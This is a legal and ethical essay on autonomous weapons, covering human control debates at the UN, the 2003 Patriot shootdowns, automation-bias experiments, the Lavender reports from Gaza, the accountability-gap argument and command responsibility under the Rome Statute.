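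Norway's answer to Singapore is the most convincing in this exchange. Norway asks that whenever the law requires someone to make a judgement, that person can apply the outcome to the weapon, which doesn't require constant control. As with the duty to cancel an attack, the last such moment may be at launch for a shell, but probably comes later for a munition that searches a populated area for hours. Finland observed that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack, and that onboard software might still be able to. This helps only if the software can recognise the reason for aborting.

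Reaching Critical Will reported that the chair had listed the phrase among existing IHL obligations in an earlier draft, then moved it to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. Critics of the phrase could reasonably see the move as a sign that it was becoming a new rule. Türkiye disagreed with that reading before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

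Türkiye's statement does not bind the other states, but the report is not a treaty either. A state accused of fielding an uncontrolled weapon could cite the statement as evidence that the group never agreed on a separate duty of human control. If there were such a duty, an investigator would only have to prove that nobody could limit what the weapon did. Without it, the investigator has to prove a breach of distinction, proportionality or precautions in the particular attack. Panama and Sri Lanka also argued that weak human control makes it harder to attribute criminal responsibility.

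### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

People often distinguish a person "in the loop", who approves each strike, from a person "on the loop", who watches and can stop the weapon. Two accidents during the invasion of Iraq show that both positions may guarantee little.

On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery, a ground-based air-defence system, shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Tornado's electronic identification signal was not working. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms, and that the criteria for classifying something as such a missile were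 too broad. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to readiness, intending to prepare for an attack and not understanding that the order would cause the system to fire.

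A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust the software. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation could be fatal. In this war, Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at defended areas while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile. This is the same base-rate problem as in the invented example of the road with 490 civilian vehicles.

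As the Vincennes disaster showed, a person can also make an error that the computers did not. Above all, he needs a way to find out whether he or the machine is mistaken.

### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice more than the evidence justifies. It can make people act on a false alarm, or miss a danger because the machine did not flag it.

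The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues published the classic demonstration in 1999. In their experiment, 80 students watched instruments and responded to events in a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. The instruments were always right, and the students knew it. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. In a follow-up published in 2000, making students answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced these errors. This gives modest support for accountability as a safeguard in itself, though students in a laboratory work under very different conditions from a battery crew.

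In a more recent experiment, closer to military decisions, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI and let them change their answers. People with almost no knowledge of AI were somewhat averse to it, those with a little were the most prone to over-trust it, and the bias levelled off among those with more. A short course that teaches operators what the system is for, without showing them how it fails, could therefore increase over-trust.

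Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) simulated decisions to kill in two experiments with 558 participants. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, decided whether one of them had been an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in about 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Some doubt was sensible because they had seen each image so briefly, but they had no good reason to think the robot had seen it better.

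The design of the review task also affects how many errors people accept. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they found accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not have to. The task was civilian and no lives were at stake, but an army that requires a written explanation for each rejection and only a click for each approval should still expect more approvals.

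Together, these experiments make it unsafe to assume that a human check catches most of a machine's mistakes. However, none of them measures how often trained soldiers approve unlawful strikes, and their percentages don't transfer to a battlefield. The December 2025 draft included a call for states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but no test for whether they had succeeded.

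### Lavender and the 20-second approval

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six anonymous intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that a sample check had found errors in about 10% of cases. One of them said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. He said he added no value beyond a stamp of approval.

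The Israeli military denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

The two accounts of the software may be compatible, since a database that combines intelligence could also produce a ranking, but they directly conflict over what the analysts did. Several insiders described the same practice, which is substantial evidence, although they were anonymous. A rule requiring independent examination doesn't show that analysts followed it. Records of how long each file stayed open and how often analysts rejected a name would help a lot in resolving the disagreement.

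If the report is right, the check could catch one obvious kind of mistake, such as a woman on a list meant to contain only men. It could not reveal that a man shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. An officer who spent twenty minutes rereading the same data might do little better. He would need independent information, such as a recent photograph or the view of a colleague who knew the case, and permission to reject the name without having to justify it.

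Workload may also explain less about the 20-second checks than it seems to. The source spoke of dozens of targets a day, and even 90 would take only half an hour at 20 seconds each. Unless the officers had many other duties, someone had decided that 20 seconds was enough.

On either account, Lavender was at most a decision-support system, so the expert group's measures, including the one on automation bias, would not apply to it. They would apply to a ship's gun that fires at missiles without human approval, though its crew may have far better control over whom it kills than Lavender's users had.

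## The accountability gap argument and the person who launches the weapon

If nobody controls which target a weapon strikes, it can seem unfair to blame anyone when it strikes the wrong one. An accountability gap exists when a weapon does unlawful or wrongful harm and no person or body properly has to answer for it. Philosophers argued more than twenty years ago that learning machines would create such gaps, and campaigners later based a legal case for banning autonomous weapons on the same idea.

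### The argument, premise by premise

The complete argument has five steps:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. When an autonomous weapon strikes the wrong target, the operator who launched it, the commander who ordered its use and the programmer who wrote its software each lacked control or foresight.
3. Nobody can sensibly blame a machine.
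4. So nobody deserves the blame.
5. It is wrong to fight with weapons whose killings typically leave nobody to blame.

The first two steps come from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is mostly about civilian machines. Matthias says the operating manual normally determines who is responsible. The operator answers for a machine that behaves as the manual describes, such as a candle that burns down a house, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't, such as a candle that explodes. This division doesn't work for a machine that learns in use, because it changes its own rules after leaving the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The technician on Earth didn't command it to do so, and the programmer could not have known what it would learn on Mars.

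Sparrow (2007) applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* and added the remaining steps. His example is an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He argues that the programmers are not at fault if they warned the buyer that this could happen, and that they become less responsible as the machine learns for itself, as parents do when their children grow up. The officer who sent the aircraft did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who makes choices that his commander does not control but is too young to answer for them. He concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the victims, for whose deaths nobody answers, or to an officer who takes the blame for something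 he did not control.

*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes the legal version of the argument. A crime requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. A robot could shoot civilians, but it cannot have a guilty state of mind, and international courts generally try only human beings. Human Rights Watch sees little prospect of convicting the operator unless she launched the weapon intending to commit a crime, and it thinks superiors and manufacturers would usually escape liability too. Its 2025 report, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, makes the same point about operators of AI weapons, stressing that they cannot understand how the machine reaches its results.

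The argument covers fewer weapons than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. Mines and ships' guns do not learn. Sparrow accepted that the "fire and forget" weapons of 2007 raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, and his case for excusing the officer depends on a machine with something like beliefs and values of its own. Human Rights Watch defines fully autonomous weapons as those without meaningful human control, so the conclusion that no human is responsible partly follows from the definition. A drone that runs a fixed neural network falls somewhere in between, because it learns nothing after launch but even its makers can't list everything it might attack.

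### Nobody to blame, no crime, or no proof

Supporters of the argument often treat three problems as one. There is a moral gap if, as Sparrow claims, nobody did anything that deserves blame for a wrongful death. There is a gap in criminal law if somebody deserves blame but no offence covers what she did. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes this legal problem as the absence of any human with the state of mind the crime requires. There is a practical gap if somebody committed an offence but investigators cannot prove it.

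Each problem needs a different remedy. A flight recorder would help only with the lack of evidence. A new offence could fill a gap in criminal law, but it would not help a prosecutor who has no evidence, and it would be unjust if nobody deserved blame.

Autonomous weapons probably do make proof harder, since a drone flying without a link may leave no record of what it detected. Human Rights Watch points out that the operator and the programmers both give the robot something like orders, so each can blame the other, even if one of them meant to kill civilians. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that the time between authorisation and strike lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the weapon did.

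Victims may want an explanation as much as a culprit. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists four gaps identified by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. Only one concerns blame. In two others, nobody can explain why the harm happened, and in the fourth, nobody is in a position to prevent it. The family in Jaura's imagined case lacks an explanation, which a conviction might not provide.

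In their August 2026 appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric predict that responsibility for errors and breaches will become "harder to establish". This most naturally describes a problem of proof, since responsibility can be hard to establish only if somebody may in fact be responsible. Their phrase about "increasingly elusive" accountability is vaguer and could include missing explanations. The text that the ICRC published does not claim that nobody would deserve blame, or that criminal law lacks an offence. The warning can therefore be right even if Sparrow is wrong. Supporting it requires evidence that autonomous strikes are harder to investigate than other strikes, and the burnt-out computers and missing video from Ukraine provide some.

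### Somebody chose to launch it

The obvious reply to Sparrow is that a person decided to use the weapon. Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander meets both conditions for blame, control and foresight. She had control because she could have left the weapon switched off, and she had foresight because anyone who sends out a machine to work on its own knows that it may make mistakes.

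The commander could foresee that the weapon might kill the wrong person, though not that it would kill this particular one. That can be enough for blame. A man who fires a rifle into a crowd with his eyes shut is to blame even though he doesn't know whom he will hit. But he has no excuse for taking the risk, whereas a commander may have an excellent one. If the danger was small and the military reason strong, she is not blameworthy just because she pressed the button. *Warfare* (2026) suggests that the operator may be a better candidate for blame than the machine, but concedes that the gap argument is strongest where the machine does something unpredictable and the blame would fall unfairly on the person who launched it.

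A second reply is that launching an unpredictable weapon is itself a wrong someone can answer for. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, take up Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers and draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, and his lieutenants are plainly responsible for killings by the children they abducted and armed. Giving a dangerous task to a person or machine unfit for it is negligent, like letting a learner drive alone. This seems right, and Sparrow's own conclusion supports it. If it is wrong to send the weapon because nobody will answer for its killings, then whoever sends it has done something wrong and can be held responsible for sending it.

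Simpson and Müller still find a smaller gap, which they illustrate with the example of a bridge. Engineers build it to carry certain loads in certain weather. If it collapses under ordinary traffic, the user, the engineer or the inspector has failed. If a flood of the kind expected once in 300 years destroys it, perhaps nobody has failed, because the extra money needed for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere.

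With some products, a single accident doesn't show whether the product is defective or has failed in a rare, expected way. Suppose a malaria drug should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. If one patient hallucinates, somebody has to count the other cases to learn whether the drug exceeds that limit. Similarly, if a weapon bombs a bus, the strike may be a rare error by a well-tested weapon or the first sign of a bad one, and investigators would need the results of many other strikes to tell.

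Other philosophers try to settle responsibility in advance. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already distributes it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. That person could resign or be dismissed, as ministers and generals already are over other people's failures, but could not be sent to prison, because a court cannot convict a general of a killing merely because he volunteered to answer for it.

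The third reply is that war has always included deaths for which nobody is to blame. Sparrow concedes this, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, and he puts anti-personnel mines in the same class. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that an accountability gap should worry us only if it is larger than the one that exists when states use human soldiers. Applying his test requires knowing how large the existing gap is.

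### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Two war crimes in Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, matter most here. The first is intentionally directing an attack against civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting. The second is intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm that is "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage anticipated. The words "clearly" and "overall" make the second crime narrower than the ordinary rule of proportionality, so an attack can be disproportionate without being a crime. The Statute includes this crime only for wars between states.

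Article 30 requires intent and knowledge for most crimes in the Statute. The accused intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The word "will" requires virtual certainty rather than a mere risk. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court confirmed in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga that this excludes recklessness. It also excludes what continental lawyers call *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees that harm may happen and accepts the risk.

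Additional Protocol I uses the broader word "wilfully". Under Article 85, wilfully making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach if it causes death or serious injury. In the trial of Stanislav Galić, whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. It relied on the ICRC's commentary, under which a person who accepts that a result may happen acts wilfully, even if he is not certain that it will.

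*Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022) explains that both treaties cover direct attacks on civilians and excessive attacks, but neither makes it a separate crime to strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. Autonomous weapons seem most likely to cause this last kind of breach. Courts have filled this gap by treating some indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so in the case of Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader whose forces fired cluster rockets into Zagreb in 1995 from too far away to hit a specific target. Bo is uneasy about stretching the crime this far, because a person who doesn't care where a weapon lands usually has a different state of mind from one who aims at civilians.

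The standard depends on the court. The International Criminal Court could try a Russian operator for a strike in Ukraine because Ukraine has accepted its jurisdiction, and it would apply Article 30. A national court would apply its country's criminal law, which may be broader.

### Three operators

The table compares three operators who launch a weapon on the country road from the earlier example. The weapon wrongly matches 2% of civilian vehicles. The first operator wants to kill civilians. The second knows the error rate and launches anyway. The third has good reason to trust the weapon. The second case is split in two because the result depends on how much traffic the operator expects.

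| Operator | International Criminal Court | Protocol I as read in *Galić* |
|---|---|---|
| Intends civilian deaths | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knows that civilian deaths are virtually certain | Possibly guilty | Probably guilty |
| Knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Reasonably trusts a tested weapon | Not guilty | Not guilty |

**An operator who intends to kill civilians** might load a target profile that matches buses and send the munition to a road full of refugees. She could not defend herself by saying that the software picked the bus, that the strike came an hour later or that she never learned who was on board, just as similar claims would not excuse someone who leaves a time bomb in a market. Human Rights Watch agrees that such an operator would be liable. She would probably claim a malfunction, but the profile she loaded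 would be strong evidence against her. In this respect, an autonomous weapon may provide better evidence of its user's intentions than a rifle does.

**The operator who knows the error rate** is the difficult case. If each civilian vehicle has the same independent chance *e* of triggering a strike, and *n* of them pass, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 2%, this gives:

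| Civilian vehicles passing | Average number of wrong strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 490 | 9.8 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10% |

On the busy road, she is as certain as anyone can be in war that the weapon will hit civilians. She doesn't know which ones, but neither does the person with the time bomb, so Article 30's requirement of knowledge is no obstacle. The rest of the crime's definition is harder for the prosecutor to satisfy. She will say that she directed the attack at the armoured vehicles, and the prosecutor will answer, as in Martić's case, that using a weapon that cannot distinguish them from civilian vehicles is an attack on both. Alternatively, the prosecutor can charge her with launching a clearly excessive attack. The court would then have to decide whether about ten civilian vehicles were clearly too many for about ten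 armoured ones, and whether she knew it.

On the quiet road, with 20 civilian vehicles, the chance is one in three. If she took every feasible precaution and the target was important enough, the attack may be lawful, in which case there is no crime to prosecute and no gap. But suppose a scout drone could have checked the road in ten minutes, she chose not to wait, and the weapon destroyed a family's car. She foresaw that this might happen, had no good reason to risk it and broke the duty to take precautions. Under the *Galić* reading, she may well have committed a war crime. Under Article 30, she very probably has not, because a one-in-three chance is far short of virtual certainty.

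The gap in criminal law is clearest here, and repeated launches make it worse. Twenty such launches would produce about eight wrong strikes on average, although civilian deaths were not virtually certain at any single launch. A court that considers the launches one at a time might find no crime in any of them.

A lower standard would not catch every careless operator either, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of an article Bo published in 2021, warns that even *dolus eventualis* would be missing in most cases where people and machines work together, because autonomy changes what the people perceive. The experiments on automation bias make this plausible. An operator whose screen shows a high-confidence green box around a lorry may never consider that it could be full of farm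 workers. If she also never read the test report, she has been negligent, but neither standard treats negligence as a war crime.

**The operator who reasonably trusts the weapon** has read the tests, which covered this terrain and season. She has checked the road and set a short time limit. The weapon hits a civilian car anyway, through a fault nobody had found. She is not guilty under any of these rules, and she shouldn't be. Criminal law treats a soldier the same way if his normally reliable cruise missile goes astray. Someone earlier in the process may have been careless, such as a tester who ignored an odd result, and the state may still owe the victim's family something. But if everyone was careful, the death is an accident, and calling the lack of a culprit an accountability gap is misleading.

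Writing about the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks, "Who intended those deaths?", and notes that the operators had chosen a category of target rather than a victim. The law does not require them to have chosen a victim. If the operator who reportedly sent the drone to the petrol station knew that it served only civilians, he committed a different war crime under Article 8, intentionally attacking a civilian object, whichever tank the software picked. His responsibility for the deaths is harder to establish because the drone hit a building on the way. A prosecutor would have to show that he meant to kill people there or was virtually certain that the attack would kill them.

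An operator can also do wrong after launch, by watching the weapon approach a bus and not stopping it. Bo (2022) finds the law on such omissions unsettled. The Rome Statute refers to "directing" and "launching" attacks, which are acts, and its drafters deleted a general provision on omissions. Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself. However, most national systems punish people who fail to prevent a harm when they have a duty to do so, and Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. Liability for an omission presupposes that the operator was able to stop the weapon. If jamming had cut her link to it, a court would have to consider what she knew at launch instead.

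### The hospital at Kunduz

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The attack killed 42 people, and no software had selected the target.

The crew meant to attack a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had reportedly seized. The aircraft had moved off course to avoid a possible missile, so the coordinates led its sensors to an empty field. The crew looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description they had received by radio, which was the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its planned orbit, its instruments pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description. Just before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Those coordinates were on the headquarters' list of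 places not to attack, but nobody there noticed the match. The charity had supplied them days earlier, and telephoned to protest during the attack.

The American military published its investigation in April 2016. It concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as suspension, removal from command and letters of reprimand, but brought no criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command, said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières replied that intention was not the right threshold and asked for an independent inquiry, which never took place.

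Votel's conclusion is probably right under Article 30, though the United States does not belong to the court. Under the *Galić* reading, a prosecutor would have had to prove that somebody on the aircraft or at headquarters realised that they might be killing civilians and carried on. Human beings controlled this unlawful attack from start to finish, and it killed 42 people. Under either reading, the legal position is much the same as for the negligent operator of an autonomous weapon, so missing intent was already a problem in the law of war crimes.

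But fault may be harder to prove when the weapon is autonomous. The investigators at Kunduz could listen to cockpit recordings and question dozens of people about what they had seen and believed, which allowed the military to discipline individuals for particular mistakes. If an autonomous weapon had mistaken the hospital for the other building, investigators would have had fewer people to question, and the explanation might have been in a neural network or in a computer that the strike had destroyed.

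Heller's test is therefore hard to apply. In a reply to him, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) agrees that a gap already exists but objects to treating it as natural. Armies publish few statistics on how often people misidentify targets, so nobody can say whether machines would do so less often. She also doubts that human and machine error can be separated. One person labels the training data, software ranks the targets, another person approves them in a hurry, and each person can honestly believe that the mistake was somebody else's. Calling the result a "mistake" then hides failures in the whole system. Heller's test is the right one for whether autonomous weapons make matters worse, but passing it would show only that they are no worse than existing cases such as Kunduz.

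Bo also worries about the opposite of an accountability gap, in which courts could blame drone operators for harm they had little control over. Accident inquiries kept blaming pilots even as automation took over much of the flying and left them with less and less control. Nobody knows whether courts will treat drone operators the same way, because when Bo wrote in 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

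### Should recklessness be a war crime?

The most direct way to close the accountability gap for the second operator is to punish recklessness. States could amend the Rome Statute so that consciously taking an unjustified risk of killing civilians is enough for criminal liability, or they could create a separate crime of indiscriminate attack. They could also make it an offence to fail to stop a weapon when one has the duty and the means to do so. Even without these changes, Bo (2025) expects prosecutions to shift towards what operators could foresee and how well they supervised, because supervision will increasingly be their only task.

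Human Rights Watch also considers liability for negligence, mainly through civil claims, and finds it inadequate. Damages may help a family, but they carry less condemnation than a criminal conviction. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* goes further by proposing a mechanism for imputing accountability in cases that individual accountability does not cover. This has merit as a way to hold governments or institutions accountable. If it meant punishing individuals for harm that was not their fault, it would produce the injustice to officers that Sparrow feared.

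There are good objections to a crime of recklessness too. Every attack near civilians involves a known risk, so a court would need to decide when the risk becomes unjustified. Bo asks whether a weapon that is wrong half the time would be indiscriminate in itself, or whether the figure should be 70%, and finds no agreed answer. Soldiers who fear prison for honest judgements may hesitate when a delay would get people killed. If the offence applied only to autonomous weapons, it could also lead a cautious commander to use artillery even where it would kill more civilians. The rule should therefore apply to all weapons, but then armies with no interest in autonomy would oppose it as well.

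The operator may also be the wrong person to punish. The people who accepted a 2% error rate, cut the testing short or wrote the manual would have had more time to think than she did. Her superiors may be held responsible for their own failures, but a prosecutor who finds only her name on the launch order will be tempted to charge only her.

A narrower offence would avoid some of this. It could punish anyone who knowingly launches a weapon outside the conditions in which it was tested, or who disables its limits on area or time without authority. The prosecutor would have to prove that the operator knew the limits and ignored them, but not what she thought about the people on the road. Like drunk driving, this would be a crime even if nobody got hurt. It would cover an operator who sends a weapon tested in the desert over a town, but not one who follows the manual and doesn't send the scout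 drone.

An amendment to the list of war crimes in the Rome Statute binds only the members that accept it, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are not members. National law could do more, and sooner. American military law already punishes negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, and neither offence requires proof that the accused intended to kill. After Kunduz, commanders could have brought charges for those offences but issued reprimands instead.

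## Command responsibility: what a commander answers for

The operator is often the most junior person involved in a strike. Someone above her accepted the weapon, chose the search area and heard about earlier mistakes. Writers on autonomous weapons often say "command responsibility" covers that person, but they give the phrase three separate meanings: the duty to organise an army under responsible officers, liability for ordering a crime, and liability for letting subordinates commit one.

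### Responsible command, orders and failures to act

The rule of responsible command concerns how armed forces are organised. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I requires them to be under a command that answers to its own side for its subordinates' conduct. Article 87 adds daily duties for commanders, who must make sure their troops know the law, prevent breaches and, where necessary, punish or report them, according to *Duty of commanders*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. An army that issued autonomous weapons with no officer in charge of them would break these rules before anyone fired. The "chain of human command and control" in the Geneva draft is also a rule about organisation, and breaking it is not in itself a war crime.

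A commander who orders a crime is liable for her own act. Under Article 25 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, anyone who orders a crime is responsible if it is carried out or attempted. A person who commits a crime through someone else is also responsible, even if that other person is innocent. Suppose a colonel knows that a road is full of refugees, tells an operator that all the traffic is military, and has him release munitions over it. The colonel has committed a crime even though the operator has not. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia could also convict people for planning a crime. The Rome Statute does not list planning separately for war crimes, so a staff officer who draws up the attack but gives no order would have to be prosecuted on another basis, such as assisting. In all these cases the prosecutor has to prove a guilty state of mind, as in a case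 against an operator.

Command responsibility proper concerns what a superior failed to do. Under Article 86 of Protocol I, a subordinate's breach does not absolve his superiors of responsibility if they knew of it, or had information from which they should have known, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. A court can convict a commander over crimes she did not order or want. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* stresses that this is not strict liability, which would make her guilty whatever she knew or did.

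Justice in Conflict traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops massacred civilians in the Philippines. He said that American attacks had cut his communications and that he had not known about the massacres. An American military commission sentenced him to death without making clear what it believed he knew. A commander who had really lost contact with his troops would have a better defence today, because the law now specifies what a prosecutor must prove.

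### Control, knowledge and measures

In 1992, Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces held Serbs at Čelebići, a prison camp in central Bosnia where guards tortured and killed prisoners. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY, 1998) convicted Zdravko Mucić as a superior because he was in practice the camp's commander. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated Bosnian forces in the area but did not command the camp. It found that the deputy commander, Hazim Delić, was not liable as a superior, but convicted him of crimes he had committed himself.

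The judges named three elements of command responsibility: a superior-subordinate relationship existed, the superior knew or had reason to know of the crime, and the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or punish the perpetrator. They also treated a subordinate's crime as a precondition for the superior's liability.

**Control** means the material ability to prevent and punish crimes, which rank alone does not prove. The judges recalled the Japanese officer Akira Muto, who knew about the atrocities at Nanking but, as a junior staff officer, could do nothing to stop them. The Tokyo tribunal did not hold him liable for those atrocities, but it did for later massacres in the Philippines, when he was Yamashita's chief of staff and could influence policy.

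With an autonomous weapon, the subordinates are the people who load the target profile, set the search area and launch it. A colonel who can order a drone crew to stand down, and can start proceedings against its members, has effective control over the crew even after the drone has lost contact. A crew on loan from the air force may have two superiors, but this does not excuse either of them. Rulings collected by the Case Matrix Network show that the tribunal has held that several superiors can be responsible for the same crime.

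**Knowledge** is where the rules differ most. If the prosecutor cannot show that a superior actually knew, each has its own substitute:

| Rule | What is enough without actual knowledge |
|---|---|
| Protocol I, Article 86 | Information that should have enabled her to conclude that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a breach |
| Čelebići judgment | Information that put her on notice of the risk and showed a need to investigate |
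| Rome Statute, military commanders | She "should have known" in the circumstances at the time |
| Rome Statute, civilian superiors | She consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |

Most lawyers read "should have known" as a form of negligence. Negligence is much easier to prove than the near-certainty that the Rome Statute usually requires, which is why the doctrine attracts people who worry about an accountability gap. But if an intelligence agency or a private company flies the drones, its head is probably a civilian superior, and a higher standard applies.

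Good records would quickly put a commander on notice. A monthly summary might show that one crew's munitions hit civilian vehicles three times as often as other crews' munitions, although all the crews use the same software over similar roads. The commander would then have to ask what that crew was doing differently. If the drones send nothing back and she never asks for other reports, she has little information to put her on notice under Čelebići. The "should have known" standard deals better with a commander who has kept herself ignorant.

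The **measures** required of a commander are those within her power. She might take a drone crew off duty, require a second officer to approve each search area, or report the crew to military prosecutors. Taking one drone crew off duty is far easier than restraining an infantry battalion scattered across a province. Preventing and punishing are separate duties, so a commander who could have stopped a crime cannot make up for failing to do so by punishing the culprits later.

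### Bemba and the limits of what a commander must do

The International Criminal Court's main ruling on the measures a commander must take concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who sent his militia into the Central African Republic in 2002 to support its president. The militia murdered, raped and pillaged. In 2016 the court convicted Bemba as the militia's commander and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

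The majority held that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure. He may consider the needs of the operation and choose the measure that disrupts it least. Judges must identify what he should have done at the time, rather than work out with hindsight everything he could have done. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to how difficult it is to investigate troops in a foreign country from a distance. Critics feared remote commanders could now satisfy the law with token inquiries.

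After Bemba, a prosecutor would have to name a specific order that the commander could have given, such as a ban on one crew flying over a particular town, rather than just say that she should have "supervised the drones better". If he said that she should have grounded every drone in the brigade, she might answer that this would have left her infantry unprotected. It would be harder to excuse not imposing a restriction that would hardly have weakened her forces. Distance is also a weaker excuse when she can lock a crew out of its software from headquarters.

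The Bemba appeal ruling left open whether a commander's failure must have caused the crime, and the judges disagreed on the point in their separate opinions. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers crimes committed "as a result of" a commander's failure to exercise control properly. The Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* takes these words to require a causal link, while noting doubts in the case law. The ICTY did not require one. A failure to punish comes after the crime, so it cannot have caused that crime, though it may encourage later ones.

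Suppose a commander learns that a crew has deliberately sent munitions to attack a market. Nobody can recall them, so she cannot save the people there. If she then fails to punish the crew, she is liable under the ICTY's approach. At the International Criminal Court, she could argue that the deaths did not result from any failure of hers, unless earlier lax discipline had led the crew to expect no punishment.

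### Why the weapon is not a subordinate

The ICTY judges required effective control over the "persons" who commit the violations. Article 87 likewise refers to members of the armed forces and other persons under a commander's control. The Rome Statute uses the word "forces", which in ordinary speech can include equipment, but the forces it refers to must be ones that commit crimes.

If an autonomous weapon hits a bus by mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented, because a weapon has no guilty mind. A similar gap contributed to an acquittal in 2008, when the ICTY's appeal judges acquitted Naser Orić, a Bosnian Muslim commander at Srebrenica. The trial judges had not established that the one culpable subordinate they identified was himself criminally responsible. A commander also cannot punish a weapon. Deleting its software would not hold anyone to account or deter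 other drones.

A commander has the same kind of control over a drone as over artillery. She can set the drone's search area to the metre, which she can't do with a platoon, so the control element may seem to fit machines well. But her responsibility for a shell depends on what she knew when she fired it, not on whether she supervised it properly. Calling the weapon a subordinate could even help her, because she could argue that she had supervised it reasonably and that the attack was not hers.

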